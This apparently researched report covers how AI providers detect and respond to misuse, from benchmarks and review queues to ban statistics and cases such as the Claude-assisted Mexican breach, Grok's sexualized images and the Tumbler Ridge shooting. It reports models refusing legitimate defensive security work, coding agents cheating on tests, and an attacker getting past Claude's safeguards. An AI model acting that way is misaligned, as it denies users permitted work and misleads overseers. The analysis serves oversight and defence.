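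Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the split-up transcripts, changed so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, action-framed monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The benchmark counts those flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, but a provider looking for misusers would want to know that someone had tried to misuse the agent.

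A large service would need a false-positive rate far below 10%, but when the researchers tried a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold. A single language model also wrote most of the transcripts, and another model labelled where the harm began in the split-up tasks. When a third model repeated the labelling for 40 transcripts, it chose the same message in only 27.

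Lead time, the difference between two methods' times to detection, is less sensitive to disagreements about when misuse began. If investigators date the start of a scam two days too late, both times shrink by two days and the difference stays the same. But this benchmark includes neither fixed rules nor detectors that learn a baseline of normal activity, so it can't show whether anomaly detection catches misuse earlier than rules do.

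### How a test can flatter the detector

A detector can falsely appear earlier than the rules if the provider tests it only on accounts that the rules eventually flagged. If a rule took 30 days to fire, a detector that flagged 1% of accounts at random every day would flag about 26% of these accounts first. Those flags would look like successful early detection because the test included only misusers. The provider should therefore compare the detector's lead over the rules with the lead that random flags would achieve at the same false-positive rate.

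A detector trained on labels that come from the rules may simply learn to imitate the rules, and its high recall would then be little evidence that it can find anything else. It may also learn from traces of the original discovery in the records, such as a reviewer's note or a restriction on the account. Losada and Crestani dealt with a similar problem when they searched Reddit for people who said they had been diagnosed with depression. They removed the post containing that statement from each person's history so that a classifier couldn't succeed by looking for the same phrase.

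They also made the comparison group harder to distinguish by including people who were active on Reddit's depression forum but weren't depressed, many of whom had a close relative with the condition. Chiu found that the system scored the posts of nine people without depression above 0.90 throughout, and attributed such errors to people writing empathetically about depression. A test of a phishing detector should likewise include people who teach others how to spot phishing.

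Randomly splitting data into training and test sets is especially bad for testing how early a detector finds misuse, because the detector may have trained on later cases of the "new" misuse it is supposed to discover. Random splits inflated DeepLog's scores in Le and Zhang's study.

Synthetic attacks tend to be tidier than real misuse. Their designers decide where the misuse begins and may build in exactly the signals that the detector measures. Real misusers can change their methods after a failed attempt. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably overestimate real safety because a real adversary can always devise attacks that a benchmark doesn't include.

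Finally, misuse that nobody found is either missing from the test or labeled "honest". This inflates recall for both methods, and it can mean that a detector's correct flag on an undiscovered fraudster counts as a false alarm. Reports from victims and outside security firms can supply some of the missing cases, but misuse that the provider's rules catch quickly may never be reported, so a test based only on these reports would be biased against the rules. A better test would also include cases the rules caught and staged misuse with a known start date, and would give the results for each group separately.

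### Familiar and unfamiliar misuse

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) gave the best-known argument for doubting that anomaly detectors will find new attacks. They observed that researchers had studied anomaly detection on computer networks extensively, yet few organizations relied on it. They explained that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter works well because it learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, whereas an anomaly detector has examples of normal activity only and must treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if those examples cover almost all normal activity. Network traffic varies too much for that, and chatbot use probably varies even more.

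In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that signatures written by people for known threats have historically worked better than generic anomaly flags. They interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that escape human control, but this conclusion appears to rest on one interview, with an AI security engineer who had worked in security detection. The engineer said of years of attempts to flag unusual server or browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". This is useful testimony from somebody who has tried, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured comparison, and the study concerns AI systems acting on their own rather than people misusing them.

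Another expert in the same study, an AI safety researcher, called anomaly detection the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before, but warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal behaviour. All three experts interviewed about behavioural signs doubted that timing could be a reliable main signal. One pointed out that attackers learned long ago to randomize the timing of their actions, so a provider should be wary of a detector that relies mainly on when a user is active.

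An anomaly detector is worth having if it finds new kinds of misuse before the provider has a rule for them, even if it doesn't beat rules on familiar misuse. Suppose a provider takes 40 days to hear about a new scam and write a rule against it. A detector that flags the first case on day 10 could lead the provider to write the rule 30 days sooner, which would also protect later victims. Clio found a spam network that Anthropic's existing filters had missed, which suggests that such gaps in coverage exist.

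The value of this depends on how often new kinds of misuse appear, how quickly the provider writes rules for them, and how many of them look unusual in the logs. The provider can measure all three with a replay. It would divide the cases by whether a relevant rule existed on the day the misuse began, then compare the detector with the rules within each group. If Sommer and Paxson are right, the detector will do badly on the cases without a rule. If it flags many of those cases well before the provider found them by other means, without many more false alarms, their argument is probably too pessimistic for AI services.

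None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison on a live AI service. Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor detected misuse earlier than another language-model monitor, but on simulated traffic. CrowdStrike's tenfold gain over its rules was in the share of known abuse caught, not in how early it was caught. The published accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't give a lead time over the companies' own rules either. A dedicated search might turn up such a figure, and providers may have measured it privately. Outside researchers can't easily run the test, because they would need private logs, confirmed cases of misuse and a dated history of the provider's rules.

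## Reviewing alerts and choosing a response

After a detector raises an alert, someone has to find out why the account's activity is unusual. The provider then has to choose a response it can justify even if the user turns out to be innocent.

### From flag to decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a deeper investigation or can be dismissed. If OpenAI bans the user, it also tries to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones, though the user can appeal.

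Suppose a detector of unusual subject matter flags the garden shop's account on Thursday at 11:05, when someone asks for a warm message to a widower. Automatic triage first checks whether the account shares a payment card with a banned one, and whether thousands of other users changed their behaviour on the same day, which would suggest a new product feature. It finds neither, so the alert goes to a reviewer, who sees one friendly letter and can't tell whether anything is wrong. The scam will go on if she closes the alert, but if she keeps it open until Friday, she can read the letter alongside the request for a line about investments, which makes the fraud fairly obvious.

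The reviewer still has to decide whom to act against. The owner has done nothing wrong, and banning the account would stop her from selling furniture. A temporary suspension would suit this case better, and OpenAI says in its help pages that it may suspend an account that seems compromised, to protect its owner.

Kath and colleagues suggest using language models to summarize lengthy evidence for reviewers and to draft explanations of decisions. This could save a lot of time, but a summary that omits a detail that clears the user would make a wrong decision more likely.

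### Staffing the queue

Suppose a provider gets 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to review. That is about 167 hours of review a day. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on alerts, the provider needs 28 reviewers on duty each day. Because alerts also arrive at weekends, it needs about 39 reviewers working five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

What the provider gets for this depends on precision:

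| Precision | Real cases a day | Hours of review per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8 | 20.8 |
| 5% | 50 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.3 |

A provider that hires too few reviewers also loses time. If its staff can handle only 900 alerts a day, the queue grows by 100 a day and reaches 3,000 after a month. A new alert then waits more than three days if reviewers take the oldest first. In the garden shop example, the detector was about 24 hours ahead of a rule against messages that mention investments. If the rule blocked the request automatically while the detector's alert was still in the queue, the rule would stop the scam first.

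Stricter triage can shrink the queue. If a program closes 70% of the alerts, the remaining 300 take 50 hours to review, which nine reviewers can manage. But if 50 of the original alerts were real and the program wrongly closes a tenth of those, five misusers a day go unreviewed. The provider can estimate how many misusers the program misses by having staff review a random sample of the alerts it closed.

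Long runs of false alarms probably also make reviewers less accurate. At 0.8% precision, a reviewer who reads 36 alerts a day sees a real case about once every three and a half working days. She could dismiss every alert unread and be right 99.2% of the time. Kath and colleagues report that human reviewers are often overwhelmed by the number of cases and the difficulty of applying complex policies consistently, but this observation is about online platforms in general and doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls.

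OpenAI uses supervision to address concerns about reviewers' mistakes. According to its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires, internal experts regularly check reviewers' work and provide more training where they find patterns of error. The report doesn't include an error rate. A provider could measure one by adding staged cases of misuse to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers miss.

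### Rank to first hit

The order in which reviewers see alerts matters as much as the number of alerts. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) measure reviewer effort by "rank-to-first-hit", the number of items a person has to read, in the order a tool suggests, before reaching the first confirmed problem. They designed it for monitoring AI agents rather than users.

Their tool compares groups of agents, such as different models taking the same test. A language model summarizes each action an agent took, leaving out details of the particular task. The tool turns the summaries into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map. For each point on the map it then calculates

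Δ = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A high Δ marks an action that this group takes often and the other groups rarely take. To pick the next action to show, the tool multiplies a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action it has already picked. This keeps the reviewer from reading many versions of the same action.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on three sets of coding tests in which some agents had cheated, for example by looking up the answer in a project's saved history. The table shows the average rank of the first hit over ten runs.

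| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The outlier detector did worse than random on one test, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its settings. They suggest that it can't distinguish isolated oddities from a pattern that a group keeps repeating. If the same is true for users, a provider should rank repeated unusual behaviour above isolated oddities.

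In the invented queue with eight real cases among 1,000 alerts, a reviewer working in random order would reach the first real case after about 111 alerts on average, or 18.5 hours. If that case were ranked fourth, the reviewer would reach it in 40 minutes. But rank-to-first-hit doesn't measure anything after the first hit, and the other seven cases could be at the bottom of the queue. A provider should also count how many real cases its staff reach before the end of the day.

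The tool works best with a comparison group that doesn't misbehave in the same way. Like Clio, it can miss misbehaviour that occurs only once or twice.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Providers can do many things short of a ban. This table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Effect on an innocent user | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|
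| Closer watching | Stricter checks, and perhaps a person reading their messages | Mostly, but nobody can unread a message |
| Warning | Worry, and perhaps fewer questions | Mostly |
| Slower service | Work takes longer | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Less capable model | Worse answers | Yes, apart from the lost work |
| Identity check | Has to hand over personal documents | Only partly |
| Suspension | Loses access to the service and perhaps to saved work | Access yes, a missed deadline no |
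| Report to the police | A possible investigation | No |

Most of these responses are already in use. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists "excessive or abnormal usage patterns" among the possible reasons for a warning, and states that a warning is not a suspension. An automated system at OpenAI tracks each account's violations and sends the warnings. In its report on 2024, the company said that the violations behind an account termination typically came from manual review. One drawback of warnings is that real misusers also learn that something gave them away.

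OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that in early 2026, automated monitors rerouted suspected hacking requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which requires individuals to verify their identity.

OpenAI's rules are harsher for developers who build on its newer cyber models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access if its traffic passes certain thresholds of suspicious activity, and the page refers to a seven-day period. If the customer labels its traffic with an identifier for each end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access, so one pupil's activity on a homework app could shut out thousands of others.

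Even a weak signal, such as a 0.1% chance of misuse, may justify watching an account, because watching one by mistake does little harm. A wrongful police report does far more harm, so reporting a user requires much stronger evidence. At a precision of 0.8%, a provider that reported every flagged account would give the police about 125 names for each real misuser.

OpenAI says it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. An anomaly score can't establish such a risk. A jump from a dozen requests a day to 412 may be a good reason to look at an account, but it doesn't show whether the user is planning violence. Not reporting an account can also have irreversible consequences, which is why OpenAI's decision not to report the account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter in Canada was so controversial.

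When harm can happen quickly, the provider may have to act before anyone has reviewed the alert. If an agent starts copying a customer database at night, its alert may be behind ten others in the review queue. The best response is probably to pause the export automatically and have a person look at it within the hour. This would delay a legitimate export, such as one for a company's annual audit, by up to an hour, but it would stop a thief from copying the rest of the database.

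Anthropic has closed accounts without knowing whether the users' aims were benign. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a New York Times report from September 2026, describes biologists who concealed their locations and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Anthropic decided that sensitive research combined with concealment was enough to close the accounts. The decision seems reasonable. Biologists have many good reasons to ask about viruses, but few of those reasons explain disguising the request.

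### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. The latest figures are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. Earlier figures are in *Platform Security* (2025) and in the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
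|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so it isn't clear why. The 2026 editions count bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, while the two older pages mention only the Usage Policy. Many of the 11.4 million bans may therefore not involve misuse, and the periods may not be strictly comparable.

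The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of the bans, but the share of bans that were wrong may be higher, because about 96.5% of bans led to no appeal. Some of those users may have been innocent but decided an appeal wasn't worth the trouble or switched to another chatbot. Anthropic may also have rejected some valid appeals. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate that Anthropic reversed appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts would have been wrongly banned. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the published figures can't rule it out. They also exclude false alarms that led to a lesser response, such as a warning.

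Reversals can also overcount errors, if Anthropic sometimes gives guilty users a second chance. I doubt this comes close to offsetting the missing cases.

Appeals against social media companies succeed more often. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reports that an independent appeals body in Dublin ruled for the user in more than three quarters of its decisions. Neither figure is a fair benchmark for Anthropic, because deleting a post is different from banning an account and people choose which decisions to contest. But the Dublin figure suggests that a company's own appeals process may leave many mistakes in place.

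OpenAI publishes less that would help here. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. Its separate EU data are hard to use for this purpose because, according to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content.

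Both companies let users who were wrongly banned appeal. OpenAI says a person reviews each appeal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users can request a review and, in most cases, export at least some of their data, but replies are taking longer than usual. A shop that depends on the service might not be able to wait.

### Who gets restricted by mistake

The best-documented false alarms in 2026 concern computer security, where defenders and attackers make much the same requests. Most involve content-based safeguards, so they show the consequences of a false alarm but not how often an anomaly detector would raise one.

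72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes a break-in at the coding platform OpenCode. The attackers stole keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services and continued the attack for two days. Leading AI models helped with the investigation at first, but safeguards blocked requests once staff uploaded code that might be malicious. OpenCode could resume the investigation only after getting special access to a less restricted OpenAI programme.

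The German article *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple weaknesses in his own project. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, then its cyber safeguards stopped the work, and he finished with GLM 5.3, an open model. Anthropic's policy expressly allows security testing on systems the user owns and states that a block isn't in itself a violation. The company offers a verification programme for exceptions.

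Some users report losing their accounts entirely. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer says that OpenAI deactivated his account in June 2026 after his team tested its own app, and then rejected his appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of security staff blames his ban on candidates' CVs that he had pasted into ChatGPT. He received a form reply to his appeal and doubts that anyone read the appeal, although OpenAI says that people review them. Nobody independent has confirmed either report.

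A larger study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), measured how often a model refused to help defenders. It analysed 2,390 real, legitimate requests from a student competition in which teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The model refused 12.2% of the requests outright. It refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of those for analysing malware, but none for reading logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, and the pattern persisted when users explained that they were defenders.

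This is good evidence that error rates differ between professions. A detector that compares malware analysts with the average customer would probably have the same problem.

OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may flag legitimate security work. It expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that could be a large portion of what security researchers send. As remedies, it offers Trusted Access and plans to judge single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. This change would keep honest users from losing access to a model because of one odd question, but it would also give up some of the evidence that builds up across an account.

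Errors can also vary by language. OpenAI says in its report on 2024 that its previous moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. The company replaced it in September 2024 and says the new model improved in 98% of the languages it tested. In nine of them, including Polish and Vietnamese, the new model did better than the old one had in English. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the report doesn't give false-positive rates by language, so it isn't clear whether users writing in Polish are still more likely to get a wrongful warning than those writing in English.

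### Questions that people stop asking

Monitoring could also harm people whom no detector flags. A nurse might avoid asking about overdoses, or a teenager might avoid asking about abuse at home, because they fear a stranger will read the question.

OpenAI replies that reviewers have limited access to users' data, work in secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality. It also says it aims to allow neutral questions about violence, such as those asked for historical or educational reasons. These policies should reduce the harm when reviewers read users' data, but they may not reassure users who don't want anyone to read it.

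Providers can't easily measure how often monitoring deters legitimate users from asking questions, because unasked questions leave no record. A provider could check whether questions on sensitive subjects became rarer after it announced new monitoring. But a drop might also mean that misusers had left, which is an intended result of monitoring.

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers have already moved to open models, including Chinese ones, which they can run on their own computers. They complain about refusals rather than surveillance, but a misuser can do the same, and the provider's logs will then contain no misuse to detect.

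### Returning the outcome to the detector

The provider can use each review decision as a label to improve the detector. If a reviewer clears the garden shop after Wednesday's burst of translations, she should mark only that burst as harmless, not the whole account. Otherwise the detector may learn to trust the account just before the scam begins. The provider should also keep unreviewed alerts separate from cleared ones, and correct the label when an appeal succeeds.

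Labels from alerts cover only activity the detector already flags, so the provider should also label some accounts picked at random. Even careful reviewers can disagree. Kath and colleagues cite research in which people agreed only moderately about whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. Language models can also be consistently too lenient or too strict. Kath and colleagues cite another study in which some older models labelled too little text as abusive, while others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much.

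More examples of confirmed misbehaviour don't always improve a monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several language-model monitors. At a false-positive rate of 5%, recall rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. They suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks at the expense of its own broader reasoning. Feeding each week's confirmed cases back into a monitor could make it worse at finding new kinds of misuse, so providers should test every update on cases the monitor hasn't seen.

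## Why misuse is often detected after the harm

By the time an AI company closes an account used for fraud or hacking, the victims have often lost money or data. The detector may have been slow, but even after it raises an alert, the misuse usually continues until someone reads the alert and acts on it. The misuser may then start again on another account.

### The stages of delay

This table splits the delay in detecting the garden shop's romance scam into stages and gives an invented time for each.

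| Stage | What happens | Time | Since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First misuse | Someone asks for a warm message to a widower | Thursday 11:05 | |
| Enough evidence | The same person asks for a line about investments | Friday 11:15 | 24 h 10 min |
| Alert | The detector runs overnight and flags the account | Saturday 03:00 | 15 h 45 min |
| Review | A reviewer opens the alert after the weekend | Monday 09:00 | 54 h |
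| Decision | The provider suspends the account | Monday 16:00 | 7 h |
| Return | The scammer starts again on a new account | Tuesday 10:00 | 18 h |

The scam runs for almost 101 hours before the suspension. A faster detector could raise the alert on Friday morning, but the suspension would come no sooner if nobody reviews alerts until Monday. A reviewer who worked on Saturdays would bring the suspension forward by up to 54 hours, even with the same slow detector.

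Each hour of delay matters more when the harm grows quickly. OpenAI estimated that a dating scam targeting Indonesian men, run with help from several ChatGPT accounts, probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. If the number was 300, each day of delay meant about ten more victims, whichever stage caused the delay.

Companies rarely publish a date for every stage of a real case. The cases below are among the best documented, and the longest delay comes at a different stage in each.

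### The Mexican government breach

In February 2026 an Israeli start-up called Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, government employees' credentials and documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. (Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so some of those records presumably belong to companies or to people who have died.)

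The first reports estimated that the campaign lasted about a month, but Gambit's fuller findings in April lengthened that estimate. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a campaign of two and a half months that reached nine agencies and ended in mid-February. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) dates the start to late December, which would make the campaign about seven weeks long. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1430* notes that the exact start date is uncertain. On either timeline, the attacker compromised roughly one more agency each week.

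The alert seems to have come from outside Anthropic. Gambit's researchers were searching online for traces of recent attacks when they found public material that included the attacker's long conversations with Claude. An Anthropic representative said that the company investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative didn't mention an earlier internal alert, though there may have been one.

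The log contained evidence of misuse almost from the start. Claude's early replies warned the user about malicious intent, and Gambit found that the attacker needed only 40 minutes to get past the model's safeguards. Claude kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign and sometimes asked for proof that the work was authorized. One refusal would have been weak evidence, because honest security testers trigger refusals too. But repeated refusals over several weeks, to a user who was also sending commands to government networks, should have been enough to prompt a human review.

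A forecast of the account's volume would probably not have helped, because the commands were suspicious for their purpose rather than their number. The campaign used more than 1,000 prompts, about 13 to 20 a day, which is close to the garden shop's usual dozen. Those prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, but a busy programmer using an AI agent could easily run 100 a day.

OpenAI and Gambit disagree about ChatGPT's part in the breach. OpenAI said that it had identified the attacker's attempts to violate its policies and that its tools had refused to comply. Gambit said the attacker got useful advice from ChatGPT and used GPT-4.1 to produce 2,597 reports on the stolen data. Both could be partly right if the models refused the openly harmful requests and answered the ones that looked like ordinary data analysis. OpenAI banned the accounts and thanked Gambit for the information, so it isn't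 clear whether OpenAI had acted before Gambit contacted it.

Gambit's account warrants some caution. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they had banned the attacker's accounts, so there is little doubt that the misuse occurred.

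### Espionage and copied outputs

A provider can also discover misuse through its own monitoring, as Anthropic did with an espionage campaign that it pieced together from separate sessions. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that it suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers of attacking about thirty targets and that a few of the attempts had succeeded. VentureBeat reports that the hackers had Claude carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

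Anthropic found this campaign without an outsider's help, which is a better result than in the Mexican case, but it did so only after the first successful break-ins. We also can't credit the detection with saving the other targets, since many of those attempts may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as good security.

Outsiders also have little evidence to check. According to Check Point Research, only Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity, and some independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own records). An outside firm recovered a forensic record of the Mexican breach, so we know more about how that breach unfolded, although the detection was worse.

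In 2026 Anthropic also reported that people had used fraudulent accounts to copy its models' outputs on a mass scale. The harm from this copying builds up gradually, because the copier needs a great many outputs and each one adds a little to the total. A database thief, by contrast, can finish in one night, after which detection only limits the consequences. Detecting the copying halfway through could prevent about half the harm, provided the copier can't carry on with new accounts. Finding the accounts that belong together therefore matters more than catching any one of them quickly.

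### Grok and the decision to act

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the social network's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. The main figures come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
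| 22–30 December | Grok posts 311,762 images in nine days |
| 31 December | Elon Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 4 January | X publicly commits to acting against illegal content |
| 5–6 January | A researcher counts about 6,700 sexualized images an hour |
| 6 January | X is already restricting some phrases, and users are rewording their requests |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
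| The following week | X stops Grok's public account from making images of real people in revealing clothing |

Between 31 December and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of them and had people check a selection. They estimate conservatively that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children. It estimated that Grok posted just over three million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 that showed children.

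The hourly count comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. She looked at everything Grok's account posted over 24 hours, according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), The Star's reprint of a Bloomberg report. The next five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Her figure for Grok fits the newspaper's estimate fairly well, since 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

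Comparing Grok's total image volume with any forecast would have raised an alarm in the first day or two. The alarm alone would not have shown that anything was wrong, because a popular new feature also produces a surge, but someone could have confirmed the misuse just by looking at the images.

A detector that compared users with each other would have done much worse, because at least 41% of the images Grok posted during the surge were sexualized images of women, and a user who asked for one looked much like everybody else. Subtracting the rise that many accounts shared would have removed the evidence. Catching individuals would not have been enough either. *Follow-Up* (2026), by Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-detection software, describes one user who made about 50 such images in a day, which was about 0.025% of the daily total.

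Simple filters might have stopped many of the requests. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) analysed 1,625 abusive requests that users made in a single hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated wording meant only to undress or degrade someone, and CIR concluded that X could easily have detected and blocked them. A filter that stopped half the sexualized images of women, starting on the first day, would have prevented about 900,000 of them by 8 January.

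The true saving would probably have been smaller. CIR found the requests partly by searching for keywords, which makes a sample look more repetitive than the full set. Copyleaks also saw users switch to indirect wording when X restricted explicit requests. A filter would have needed regular updates, but keeping it current doesn't look hard. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children, and X's staff could have done the same search.

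X knew there was a problem by 4 January at the latest, but took four more days to limit the feature to paying users. At the average rate for the period, Grok would have posted about 800,000 sexualized images of women in those four days. CIR found that even after the limit, anyone could still make such images on Grok's website without logging in. Conger and colleagues report that the later, stricter ban didn't cover the website or the app. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X eventually blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

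X had commercial reasons to hesitate. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* cites a CNN report that Musk had complained at a meeting before the surge about the restrictions on Grok's image features. Many victims told reporters that X had not answered their complaints, according to Fortune (2026). None of this proves why X waited, and the company didn't reply to the New York Times. But a better detector would have added very little, because users, critics and several governments were already telling X about the problem.

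### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it that month but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

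Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. A police spokesman confirmed in Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

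The stages up to the ban took weeks at most, and the alert came eight months before the attack. This is the earliest detection in any of these cases, measured only by the time from alert to harm. Flagging the account a few days sooner would almost certainly have made no difference.

What happened between the review and the decision is now the subject of lawsuits. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), victims and witnesses allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders vetoed it. They also allege that the decision was up to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. His denial leaves open whether anyone else overruled the safety team.

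In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI explains that it set a high bar for police referrals because they raise privacy concerns and an unannounced police visit can be distressing. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* quotes a different explanation from the families' lawyers, who claim that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands".

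That claim is an allegation, but any service with hundreds of millions of users would face the problem it describes. Suppose 2,000 accounts looked as alarming as this one, and one of their owners went on to kill. Reporting all 2,000 is worthwhile if failing to report the killer is at least 1,999 times as bad as sending the police to someone harmless. With eight people dead and about 25 injured, many people would say it is. But the police would then have 2,000 names and little reason to investigate this one first.

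It is also hard to know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the attacker from earlier contacts over her mental health. Roblox, a gaming platform, had banned her account over a game that simulated a mass shooting, and posts attributed to her had appeared on a website devoted to gore. A detector running on one company's logs could not have connected these facts, but the police might have done so if OpenAI had called them.

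The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it learned of her second account only after her name became public. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports the province's claim that OpenAI held a name, an email address and internet addresses for both accounts. If the details matched, a simple rule that compared new accounts with banned ones could have found the second account without a model of normal behaviour. The families claim in their lawsuit that OpenAI also tells banned users how to resume using the service.

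OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. It no longer requires a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated alerts. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in a letter in April 2026.

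In her letter, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which would put it before the shooting. If so, OpenAI may already have had criteria that this account would have met, but no practice of applying them to old cases. Whenever a provider changes its threshold for a serious harm, it could apply the new threshold to accounts it banned under the old one, if it still has the records. This would take much less work than building a new detector, because staff have already read the conversations.

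### What the known cases leave out

Most cases become public because someone was harmed. A victim complains, a security firm finds stolen data, or police name a suspect. Misuse that becomes public this way will nearly always have been detected after the harm, however good the provider's detectors are.

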